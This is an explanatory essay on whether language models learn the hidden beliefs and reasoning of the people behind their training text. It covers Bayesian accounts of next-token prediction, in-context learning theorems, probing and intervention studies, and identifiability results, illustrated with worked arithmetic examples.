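# Do language models learn the hidden thought processes behind text?

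## What is a hidden variable, and what is claimed about language models?

A hidden variable, also called a latent variable, is a quantity that influences data but does not appear in it, so its value has to be inferred. Writers' thoughts are hidden variables because what people believe, want and feel shapes the words they write, but most of it is never written down. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text. Some researchers hold that a model that predicts this text well enough must also have learned to infer the writers' thoughts, while others hold that it learns only patterns of words.

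Psychologists have worked with hidden variables for more than a century. Nobody can measure extraversion directly, so researchers infer it from answers to questions such as whether people enjoy parties or talk to strangers. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of a population are extraverts, who say yes to any such question 90% of the time, and half are introverts, who say yes 20% of the time. A person picked at random says yes to the question about strangers 55% of the time. If that person has already said yes to the question about parties, the figure rises to 77%, because the first answer makes it more likely that they are an extravert. Among extraverts, it stays at 90% whatever they said about parties. Once the hidden variable is known, one answer no longer helps predict another. This is called local independence, which Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden describe in *The Theoretical Status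 of Latent Variables* (2003) as the basic statistical idea of the method.

A clerk with no notion of extraversion could also arrive at 77% by counting how often the two yeses occur together. Much of the dispute about language models is over whether they resemble the psychologist or the clerk. Borsboom and colleagues point out that an indefinite number of theories can explain any set of data, so if the psychologist's trait model fits the answers, that supports the trait's existence but doesn't prove it.

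Two other uses of the word "hidden" cause confusion. In quantum physics, hidden variables are hypothetical extra properties of particles that would fix outcomes the standard theory gives only as probabilities. That meaning is not relevant here. In a neural network, the "hidden states" of the "hidden layers" are the numbers computed between input and output, and engineers can print out all of them. The open question is whether these numbers carry information about the hidden variables in the world that produced the data.

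### Prediction, weights and activations

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Next-token prediction means training the model to give high probability to the token that follows. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so the penalty for a probability of 1 in 1,000 is about ten times the penalty for 1 in 2. The writer's reasons for choosing a word, such as knowledge, mood or a wish to impress, affect training only through this penalty.

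Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how the model processes any text. After training, the weights stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, and they differ from text to text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer's most important activations form its residual stream. This is a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. In simplified form, the vector leaving a layer equals the vector that entered it, plus what the layer's attention part brings in from other positions, plus what its feed-forward part computes at that position. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel, since later layers can use whatever earlier layers added. If a model infers halfway through a letter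 that the writer is angry, the residual stream is the natural place to look for that inference.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a small experiment with an imagined encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and lists ten statements that author believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 of these articles without labelling them by author. A simple linear predictor then identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token of a new article. When Andreas initialized the network with the average activations from A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the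 time.

The phrase "a thought encoded in the weights" can mean two things. It can mean that the weights contain a general procedure for inferring what a writer believes, as they clearly did in the toy encyclopedia. It can also mean that the model contains the belief of a particular writer in a particular article. That belief is present in the activations, and only while the network processes that article. People who argue about whether models "contain thoughts" often have different meanings in mind.

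### The claim in its proponents' words

The best-known statement of the claim comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether next-token prediction could at best match human performance. Sutskever disagreed, saying that a model which is good enough at the task must understand "the underlying reality" that gave rise to each token. People have thoughts, feelings and ideas, he said, and "all of those could be deduced from next-token prediction". Earlier that month, according to the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, that a network which compresses the statistics of text very well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", including people's hopes, dreams and motivations.

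Andreas makes the more guarded claim that models *sometimes* infer "approximate, partial representations" of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person who produced a text, and of other people mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations help cause what the model writes next. In his account of where text comes from, a person with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate, and that intention produces an utterance. Only the utterance ends up in the training data. The beliefs are those of whoever wrote the text, and Andreas sees no reason to expect a model trained on text by people who disagree to hold a single view of its own.

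A third version comes from *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn of catastrophe from advanced AI. The page describes a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor considers it in silence and then answers. The page argues that predicting the answer accurately involves predicting the silent thoughts, which requires predicting how the professor understands the question and what the professor knows. A model that could predict a novel answer the first time it appears would therefore have to do novel reasoning about physics at least as well as the professor.

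The example conflates representing what the professor thinks with solving the physics problem. A model might reach the professor's answer by a derivation the professor never considered. The argument also assumes that the model predicts novel answers well, and how closely a real model comes to that has to be measured.

All three versions concern what a model learns from predicting text. Developers now train released models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at some task. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that the outputs are then no longer pure predictions. Anything found inside a current assistant could come from either stage of training.

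### The case that models learn only patterns of words

The opposing view is usually called "stochastic parrot", a phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) reject this view in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, but they state it in a testable form. The strong hypothesis, as they call it, is that token co-occurrence, surface syntax and similar symbolic patterns are enough to explain everything a model does.

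In its strongest form, the argument against the claim that models learn thought processes is that a model observes only tokens, never thoughts. Thoughts shape words and so leave regularities among them, and a large enough catalogue of those regularities will yield text that looks thoughtful. The clerk also gets 77%, so both sides expect impressive output, and it cannot count as evidence that models learn thought processes. Zimmerman and colleagues accept this last point, writing that plausible output does not reveal the process that produced it.

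A weaker version of the argument holds that language models by definition cannot capture any structure behind strings of words, because they are statistical and learn from those strings. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) calls this the "String Statistics Strawman" and replies that the conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. Scott Alexander makes a related reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He points out that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. What a system does inside is a separate matter from what its training rewarded. This seems right, and it leaves the parrot hypothesis as an empirical claim about what particular models have learned.

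Experimental evidence counts against the strong sceptical claim that language models learn only surface patterns in words. Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages to several models without giving examples of correct output. They chose rules for which familiar word patterns would often favour the wrong output, and collected 50 responses per model for each rule. For every rule at least one model clearly followed the instructions, and for most rules most models did, though surface patterns still strongly influenced their output. Word counts alone would have given a model no basis for following the rules. But following a described rule is not the same as representing the mind of the person who described it, so a more careful sceptic can accept that models learn abstract patterns and still deny that any of those patterns represent somebody's beliefs or feelings.

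### Three claims that need different evidence

"Models learn the hidden thought processes behind text" covers at least three claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

- **The writer claim:** models represent the beliefs, goals, feelings and procedures of the people who wrote or appear in a text.
- **The computation claim:** models carry out reasoning steps of their own that they do not write down.
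- **The same-process claim:** the steps inside the model match those that produced the human text.

A model's output is weak evidence for any of these claims, as one of Andreas's examples shows. He gave GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, it had Pat predict that the ball would land first. We would expect these results if the writer claim were true, but we would also expect them from a system trained on many textbook passages about naive observers and falling objects.

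Better evidence for the writer claim would be activations inside the model that track what Pat believes, including in stories where the belief is false and no wording reveals it. Researchers look for such activations with probes, which are simple predictors trained to read a chosen quantity from activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a successful probe as showing where information resides, and look to interventions to show whether the model uses it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a mapping between a model's internal states and some fact about the world does not establish that the model represents that fact.

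The intervention would change the activations for Pat's belief to see whether Pat's predictions and actions in the story change to match. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test on a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers flipped a disc from black to white in the network's internal record of the board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. The writer claim would be weaker if probes found nothing beyond the topic and the vocabulary, or if erasing the supposed belief didn't make the model's predictions worse.

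Evidence for the computation claim would be an unspoken intermediate, a concept that the model computes on the way to its answer and that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. If a model is asked for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the intermediate would be France. If a researcher swaps the activations for France with those for Japan and the answer changes from the euro to the yen, the model was taking that step. If the swap does nothing, the model may have tied the tower to the euro directly. This claim doesn't involve anyone's state of mind, so it can be true where the writer claim is false. Computing an unspoken intermediate is also different from chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In the 2023 interview, Sutskever told Patel that models were bad at multi-step reasoning done silently and quite good at it when they could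 "think out loud". If models had failed at every silent task that needs more than one step, that would have been strong evidence against the computation claim.

The same-process claim is much stronger, and few of the writers above defend it. Andreas says explicitly that his claims do not make models human-like in any general sense. Supporting the same-process claim would require independent knowledge of how people do the task, and evidence that the model takes the same steps in the same order, finds the same cases hard and makes the same mistakes. Finding that the model uses a procedure no person uses would count against the claim, though this depends heavily on the level at which the procedure is described. Alexander discusses research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, into how the model predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents the relevant quantities as helical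 curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates them to make comparisons. People are not aware of doing anything like this when they type, but Alexander says human neurons probably do something about as strange. Differences in how people and models learn are harder to dismiss. In Patel's second interview with him, *Ilya Sutskever*, in November 2025, Sutskever still described training text as the world "projected by people onto text", but he also said that models generalize dramatically worse than people do.

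Psychologists met a version of this problem long before language models existed. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of John, who has a 70% chance of answering a test question correctly, given his level of intelligence. That could mean that John himself would get it right seven times in ten, or that seven in ten people at his level always get it right and the rest never do. Psychologists' standard models fit both cases equally well, so Borsboom and colleagues conclude that these models reveal almost nothing about what happens in one person's head during the test. Similarly, a language model could be excellent at predicting what a certain kind of writer will write next without containing anything that resembles how any one of them came to write it.

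## Why would predicting the next word require inferring a writer's thoughts?

The argument that good prediction requires inference about the writer rests on two rules of elementary probability. Let z be a hidden variable, such as what the writer believes, and suppose for simplicity that it has a limited number of possible values. The probability of the next word is the sum of its joint probabilities with each value of z, and each joint probability is a product of two others. With the sums running over all values of z:

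p(next | past) = Σ p(next, z | past) = Σ p(next | z, past) × p(z | past)

The right-hand side is an average of the word's probability under each value of z, weighted by how likely that value is given the text so far. The weights p(z | past) make up a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the values of a hidden variable, given the text so far. Each new word changes the weights by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each value's weight by the probability that value gave to the word that appeared, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

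Training pushes a language model towards this rule even if nobody builds it in. The average penalty over a large body of text has two parts. One comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, and no predictor can avoid it. The other is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. An ideal predictor therefore outputs exactly the weighted average above. It behaves as if it held a belief state only in the sense that, when a remark makes one value of z more likely, its predictions shift just as they would if it had updated such a state.

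Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, work out what a network's internal summary of a text must contain. If the next word depends on the earlier ones only through a hidden variable z, the summary needs only the belief state, which is the probability of each value of z given the text so far. But in ordinary language a reply depends on the question as well as on the person replying, so the summary would need to include both.

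### A pupil who may forget to carry

Suppose a model trains on transcripts of pupils doing addition. 80% of the pupils usually carry correctly but give the no-carry answer 5% of the time. The other 20% usually forget to carry and give the no-carry answer 90% of the time. All other answers are correct, and the transcripts don't identify which kind of pupil is answering. A teacher asks for 17 + 25, and the pupil gives the no-carry answer, 32.

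Before the pupil answered, the probability of 32 was 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22. Pupils who forget to carry account for 0.18 of that 0.22, so the probability that this pupil forgets rises from 0.2 to 0.18 / 0.22, or about 0.82. The teacher then asks for 38 + 14, where the no-carry answer is 42. The probability of 42 is now 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.05, or about 0.75. It would have been 0.22 without the first answer, and about 0.07 if the pupil had got the first sum right.

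Learning this lowers the penalty. A predictor that ignores the first answer has an average penalty of 0.53 nats (units based on natural logarithms) when predicting the second. One that uses the first answer has a penalty of 0.33 nats, averaged over all the first answers pupils might give. The difference, 0.20 nats, is the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much one helps to predict the other. A predictor that knew for certain which kind of pupil was answering would still average 0.22 nats, so a single answer provides about two-thirds of the reduction possible from knowing the pupil's procedure.

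### How short texts teach a shared pattern

Two answers are weak evidence about one pupil, but training combines the evidence from all the pupils. If 1,000 pupils each answer two such sums, about 164 will give the no-carry answer both times. If all pupils were alike and each made this mistake 22% of the time at random, the figure would be about 48. This surplus appears only across many transcripts, but a model that doesn't use it will have a total loss about 200 nats higher on the thousand second answers. If each pupil had answered only one sum, the transcripts would contain no evidence of the two kinds of pupil.

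A language model could learn how jealousy affects writing even from short conversations between strangers. Three messages from one jealous person provide little evidence, but millions of people have written while jealous, and the model can learn whatever patterns their writing shares. It can then apply those patterns to a new writer after a few lines.

The clerk from the previous section could make the same predictions by keeping tallies, but the table would have to be enormous. There are 3,645 sums of two two-digit numbers that require carrying from the units column, which makes more than 13 million ordered pairs of different sums. Most pairs might never occur in the transcripts. A model that computes how likely the pupil is to forget, and applies that to whatever sum comes next, can handle pairs that aren't in the transcripts. This is a good reason to expect training to favour something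 like a belief state, but it isn't a proof, because a cruder rule, such as "a wrong answer makes another wrong answer more likely", could replace some of the tallies without representing anything about carrying.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The best-known attempt to turn this reasoning into a theorem about language models is *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. In the paper's example, the prompt gives Albert Einstein's nationality as German and Mahatma Gandhi's as Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", though nobody trained it specifically to learn from examples.

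Their explanation is that training documents have a hidden "concept" that persists from sentence to sentence. For example, in a short encyclopedia biography, a nationality tends to follow the name, and then an occupation. A model that infers the concept predicts the rest of the document better. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the same inference lets the model do the task. In their mathematical version, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each one. The concept sets the probabilities of moving from state to state. The language model's answer is then the weighted average from the start of this section, with an integral in place of the sum.

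The difficulty is that prompts don't look like training documents. A biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps could mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues compare the prompt's true concept θ* with each rival θ, using the average log-likelihood ratio per example, rₙ(θ). After n examples, the evidence multiplies the weight of the rival relative to the true concept by exp(n × rₙ(θ)). If rₙ(θ) settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. They prove that this happens if, for every rival,

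Σ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε(start) + ε(delimiter)

where the sum runs over the tokens of one example. The left side measures how much worse the rival predicts those tokens than the prompt's true distribution does. The right side bounds the error from the unnatural starts and jumps. When the condition holds, the model's top answer approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows. When some rivals are too similar to the true concept, the theory still gives an error bound that falls as the examples get longer.

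The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The model has matched the distribution of its training text exactly.
- The prompt's concept is one of those that generated the training documents.
- Under that concept, every move between hidden states has some minimum probability.
- Separators such as line breaks are not much more likely under one concept than another.
- The examples start in roughly the way that text normally starts after a separator.

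Real text doesn't come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) rightly notes that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. The concept also lasts for a whole document, whereas a writer can change their mind mid-sentence.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. The networks learned in context, and did so better with more and longer examples. In-context learning failed when all the documents came from a single concept, which left nothing to infer. This is the best evidence here that the ability came from inferring a hidden variable. In-context learning also failed when the training text consisted of random transitions and when the prompts used concepts absent from training. However, putting the same four examples in a different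 order changed accuracy by 10% to 40%.

Later theorists relaxed some of the assumptions. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), one group derived an upper bound on the error of log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture that generates the text and τ is the length of the context. Bounds of this form arise because a Bayesian predictor that starts with N equally likely possibilities incurs a total extra penalty of at most log N for not knowing the right one, however long the text is, so the average penalty per token falls as the text grows.

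### Limits of the argument

Training rewards a model for inferring a hidden variable only to the extent that the variable changes the text still to come. The formula at the start of this section is true of any variable, including the pupil's shoe size. But if shoe size has no bearing on the answers, every value gives the same prediction, so the weights make no difference and inferring it doesn't help. Suppose one pupil forgets to carry because of tiredness and another because nobody taught them how. Telling them apart improves prediction a little if the tired pupil is more likely to ask for a break, but not at all if both go on to write exactly the same things. The next section discusses different procedures that always produce identical text.

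Inferring a rare hidden variable also improves predictions very little on average. If only one pupil in 1,000 forgets to carry, the average reduction in loss from using the first answer drops from 0.20 nats to about 0.0001. The answer 32 would then raise the probability of forgetting only to about 2%, since ordinary slips by other pupils would cause it far more often. Longer transcripts help, and three no-carry answers in a row would raise the probability to about 85%. But a real model has limited capacity and data, and many larger improvements to learn first. An idea that one person had once, and that only slightly affected one paragraph, is about the least useful thing it could learn to infer.

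The most important limit on the claim about writers is that a predictor can behave as if it had inferred z without representing z separately. For example, a complete table of all 13 million pairs would give the same 0.75 as Bayes' rule. A transformer can also use all the earlier text at every position, so it could compute each prediction from scratch without keeping a running estimate about the pupil.

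### Do real models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Real models are not ideal predictors, so researchers have to measure how far they fall short. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's squared error in context into two parts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal Bayesian predictor. This uncertainty shrinks as the context grows. The second, the "Bayes gap", is the distance between the trained model and that ideal.

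In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) designed tasks where they could calculate the correct belief state exactly and a network could not succeed by memorizing. Small transformers trained only on these tasks matched the correct answer to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits. Networks of similar capacity without attention had errors orders of magnitude larger. So transformers can learn this kind of inference, but this doesn't show whether general training on text teaches it.

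In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested general-purpose models. They showed a model 50 coin flips and asked for the probability that the next one would be heads. Then they had the model invent further flips before answering, and averaged its answers over many such inventions. A Bayesian's average would stay the same, because invented flips contain no new information. With 25 invented flips, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100, failures became more frequent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version with invented patient records. Falck and colleagues conclude that this falsifies the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. That seems right for the exact hypothesis, but as they acknowledge, a general-purpose model could at best approximate Bayesian inference, and small deviations add up over a long invented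 sequence.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) also used coin flips, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, and reached a more favourable conclusion. All the models they tested started out biased towards heads, but then updated roughly as a Bayesian would, except that they gave older flips less weight. In the best-fitting estimates, each new flip multiplied the weight of earlier evidence by between 0.31 and 0.91, depending on the model, which amounts to a memory of between about one and a half and eleven flips. But these estimates come from sequences in which the coin's bias changed halfway through. A Bayesian who expected coins to change would also discount old flips, so the discount isn't clearly an error.

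*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could infer something closer to a person's state of mind than a coin's bias. Seven models were shown a user's film ratings, with the titles removed, and asked which of four types of user had given them. Their distance from the ideal answer, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100, fell from about 61 for the smallest models to 45 for the largest. When the models predicted the same user's rating of a new film, the distance rose with size, from 28 to 53 in the Llama family and from 37 to 66 in the Qwen family. Some gap was inevitable because the ideal reasoner had fuller information about the user types, but that doesn't explain why the larger models were worse at predicting ratings.

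In another of their tasks, a second language model played patients who exaggerated their symptoms, understated them or reported them accurately. When asked, the strongest models put about 80% probability on the patient's true reporting style by the middle of the conversation, but they did not reliably correct for it when judging how urgent the case was. This is a problem for the simple version of the argument, which holds that models infer hidden variables because doing so improves their predictions. All seven models date from 2024 and have at most 70 billion parameters, so the largest current models may do better.

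Newer models still fail when they have to answer immediately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested five models, three of them from 2026, on a game of 20 Questions and on identifying fictional proteins from experimental results. Without written reasoning, every model ended up giving the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, the three newer models came very close to the exact answer on the simpler protein problems. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could only reason in text, but matched the ideal once it could run code.

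These successes show that models can apply Bayes' rule explicitly, much as a student can with pen and paper. This section's argument is about inference a model makes while computing the next word, without writing out any steps, so the results without reasoning are more relevant. They count against the idea that training on text produces a general-purpose Bayesian reasoner. They count less against the claim that models infer writers' thoughts, because training text offers far more practice at inferring what people think than at interpreting tables of protein probabilities.

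Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied both behaviour and activations in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. In their task, a model recommends one of three flights to a user, then sees which one the user prefers, and repeats this over five rounds. The hidden variable is how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time. The researchers compared how often three versions of Google's Gemma 2 made the same recommendation as an ideal Bayesian. The version without special training agreed little more often than chance, which is one time in three. The version trained on users' choices agreed 69% of the time, and the version trained on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations agreed 84% of the time. Ordinary next-word training resembles training on users' choices, since it shows the model what people did and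 never what an ideal reasoner would have guessed. With unlimited data, training on users' choices should teach much the same inference as training on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations, but in practice it produced much lower agreement.

Probes could read beliefs about the user's preferences from the activations of both specially trained versions. Tsvilodub and colleagues then overwrote those activations with ones that represented different preferences. In the version trained on the ideal Bayesian, the recommendations usually changed or stayed the same as they should have, with a balanced accuracy of 77%. In the version trained on users' choices, the figure was 52%, close to chance. Even in the more Bayesian version, probes could still read the belief in upper layers where overwriting it had no effect. This version's agreement with the ideal fell from 84% to 56% when the researchers restricted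 its attention so that it could only update round by round, but only to 68% when they let it gather all the evidence at once. Its recommendations usually resembled those of a reasoner who revises a belief after every round, but the model seems to have relied more on combining evidence from the whole conversation at once.

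## Can text alone settle which hidden variables produced it?

Suppose two pupils, Maya and Tom, both answer 32 when a teacher asks for 17 + 25. Maya adds each column but never carries, so she writes only the 2 from 7 + 5 = 12, then adds 1 and 2 to get 3. Tom finds the correct sum, 42, then subtracts the carried ten because he thinks it has to be taken away again. They give the same answer to every sum with a total below 100. If the training text contains only such sums and their answers, no amount of it can show which procedure a pupil uses.

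Statisticians would say the procedure is not identifiable. A hidden structure is identifiable if no other structure gives the same probabilities for everything that can be observed. If θ is a complete description of the hidden structure and p(θ) is the distribution of text it produces, identifiability means that p(θ) = p(θ′) only when θ = θ′. Often, people can prove only that if p(θ) = p(θ′), then θ and θ′ are the same except for some harmless difference, such as swapping the names of two groups.

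Other kinds of text would distinguish Maya from Tom. Larger sums might, since for 67 + 58 Maya drops both carries and gets 15, while Tom subtracts ten from 125 and gets 115. Their slips might also differ. If Tom sometimes subtracts ten when he carried nothing, he will answer 46 to 31 + 25, which Maya's procedure would not produce. The most direct evidence would be a spoken remark in the transcript, such as "forty-two, take away ten", but a pupil could drop the carry and then work out 42 for show. More text can rule out particular explanations, but never every possible one.

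A model can learn from many transcripts that both procedures exist, even if only some pupils make the remarks. Suppose half of all pupils use each procedure, and those who use Tom's mention the true total in one answer out of ten. If a new pupil gives ten answers without a remark, the probability that they use Tom's procedure falls from 50% to about 26%, because a pupil using it would probably have made a remark by then. A large body of text can therefore reveal that a hidden variable exists while a particular text leaves its value uncertain.

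### How much text per writer?

Sometimes text can't settle which hidden variables produced it only because each writer has written too little. In the previous section's example, 80% of pupils gave the no-carry answer 5% of the time and 20% gave it 90% of the time. Suppose that in a different class, 70.5% of pupils never give it and 29.5% give it 74.5% of the time. If each pupil answers two sums, the two classes produce the same mix of transcripts. About 164 pupils in 1,000 give the no-carry answer twice in both classes, and every other combination of answers is also as common in one class as in the other. With a million such transcripts, a reader could tell that pupils differ, but not which of the two classes the transcripts came from.

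A third answer from each pupil distinguishes the classes, since about 146 in 1,000 pupils in the original class give the no-carry answer all three times, compared with about 122 in 1,000 in the other. In general, working out the proportions and error rates of k kinds of pupil requires 2k − 1 answers like these from each pupil.

Richer text can make hidden variables identifiable in other ways. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives conditions under which the hidden variables behind written reasoning are identifiable. One condition is that each hidden choice leaves its own local cue in the text. Tom's spoken remark would be such a cue, but his answers alone contain none.

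### A theorem about recovering concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to prove that next-token prediction recovers hidden variables. They assume that text comes from hidden concepts c, such as topic, sentiment or intent, which may influence one another in any way. The concepts produce both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) × p(y | c) × p(c)

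The sum runs over all joint values of the concepts, such as "angry and writing about football".

A language model computes its predictions from two vectors. One is f(x), its final activations for the context, and the other is g(y), a fixed vector for each token. The logarithm of the odds between tokens y and y₀ equals the dot product of f(x) with g(y) − g(y₀). The activations are therefore tied to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, and Bayes' rule ties those to the concepts. Averaging Bayes' rule over the concepts, with weights p(c | y), gives

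log p(y | x) = Σ p(c | y) × log p(c | x) + b(y) − h(x, y)

Here b(y) doesn't depend on the context, and h(x, y) is the average of log p(c | x, y) with the same weights. If h contributes almost nothing to the odds between tokens, it follows that

f(x) ≈ A × log p(c | x) + b

where log p(c | x) is the list of log-probabilities for all joint values, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The activations would then contain the belief state on a logarithmic scale, mixed together by a linear map. This would help to explain why simple linear probes so often work.

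The result depends on these assumptions:

- The model's predictions match the true distribution of text exactly.
- Concepts and tokens are discrete, and the next token depends on the context only through the concepts.
- There is a set of "anchor" tokens whose vectors g(y) − g(y₀) point in enough independent directions to span the whole activation space. Liu and colleagues call this diversity.
- The context and next token together almost determine the concepts. The probability left over for all but the likeliest joint value is ε, and the approximation holds as ε approaches 0.
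- Learning that the next token is one anchor and not another, without seeing the context, barely changes the probabilities of the concepts. The total change has to shrink faster than 1 / |log ε|.
- When the context is known, swapping one anchor for another changes the log-probability of each joint value by at most δ, which also approaches 0.

Diversity is easy to satisfy, because vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens and activation vectors usually have only thousands of entries. Natural text probably violates several of the other conditions. Feelings come in degrees rather than discrete values. The next token often depends on the exact words so far, as when a writer repeats a name or closes a quotation, so the "concepts" would have to include those words. And text rarely comes close to determining what its writer was thinking, so the theorem gives the writer claim little support.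 Liu and colleagues note that a sentence may not show a speaker's intent, for example. For Maya and Tom, ε stays at one half however many small sums they answer.

The last condition seems too strong even for an idealized text. By Bayes' rule, if swapping anchors changes the log-probability of every joint value by at most δ, then the log-odds between those anchors differ by at most 2δ from one context to another. As δ approaches 0, the odds stop depending on the context. Because the anchors' vectors span the activation space, f(x) would also stop depending on the context, unless those vectors were almost linearly dependent. Liu and colleagues describe the condition as applying to the joint values relevant to the text at hand, which is more reasonable, but h is an average over all joint values. The theorem helps explain why activations might be linear in log-probabilities, but it is less convincing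 as a proof that they are.

The theorem also leaves open which concepts the model has learned. Suppose the hidden variables are whether the writer is angry and whether the writer is hurried, which gives four combinations. The variables "angry" and "exactly one of angry and hurried" distinguish the same four combinations, though most people wouldn't find the second variable natural. The list of log-probabilities is identical under both codings, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the one people find natural.

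The result also doesn't guarantee that anyone could recover the probabilities from the activations. The abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* in its listing for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, describes the linear map as invertible. But 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million possible combinations, each with its own probability, and a vector of 4,096 numbers cannot hold a million independent values. Recovery would be possible if the concepts were independent given the text, because each joint log-probability would then be a sum of 20 separate terms.

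Liu and colleagues first tested their theory on artificial data generated from random networks of yes-or-no concepts. They trained a model to predict a hidden part of the data from the rest, then used a linear classifier to read the concepts from the model's activations. The classifier became more accurate with more observed variables, as the theory predicts, because more observations determine the concepts more precisely.

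To test real models, the researchers used 27 sets of examples that differ in a single concept, such as male versus female. For each concept, they computed the direction in activation space that separates its two sides and trained a linear classifier. In the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families, each classifier aligned much more closely with its own concept's direction than with the others. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the directions and classifiers came from the same examples, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

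Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features without being given any concepts to look for, did less well. Even the best-matching features had correlations below 0.8 with the concepts' estimated probabilities. None of these concepts is a thought that a writer left out of the text.

### What models with the same predictions have in common

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, make no assumptions about hidden concepts. They conclude that if two models give every token the same probability in every context, the parts of their activations that affect the predictions must be related by an invertible linear map. Those parts must therefore have the same number of dimensions, even if one model has longer activation vectors.

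Any part of a model's activations that doesn't affect its predictions is free to vary. Suppose the activations have three entries, but the token vectors differ from one another only in the first two. Changing the third entry never changes a prediction, so two models with identical output could store completely different things there, and one could store nothing. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that this matters for some newer designs, which feed activations back into the model in place of written tokens. Good next-token predictions don't guarantee that the activations will behave well when used that way.

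*All or None*, by Marconato and colleagues, studies linear properties, such as whether a linear probe can answer a question about a text. For example, suppose the question is "Is the text written in English?" In some models, a linear function of the activations at the end of the text gives the odds between "yes" and "no" that the model would assign if the question came next. The paper proves that if one model has this property in the part of its activations that affects predictions, every model with the same predictions has it too. The same would be true of "Is the writer angry?" If the property exists, it follows from the predictions and isn't an accident of one training run, but the theorem doesn't show that any model has it.

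In many models, the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues also show that the parts of these differences that affect predictions are parallel exactly when the log-odds between "easy" and "easiest" are proportional to the log-odds between "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context. The parallel differences therefore reflect a regularity in the model's predictions, and Marconato and colleagues point out that meaningless strings could have them too.

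In theory, variation in the free part could hide such parallels, yet researchers see them clearly in real models. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold, or that the architecture or the training algorithm favours some equivalent models over others. If the second explanation is right, what a model learns depends on its architecture or training algorithm as well as on the text.

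All of this concerns the final activations. In the mathematics, f(x) can be any function, computed by any steps. One model could reach a vector by Maya's procedure and another the same vector by Tom's, so identical predictions can't establish the computation claim or the same-process claim.

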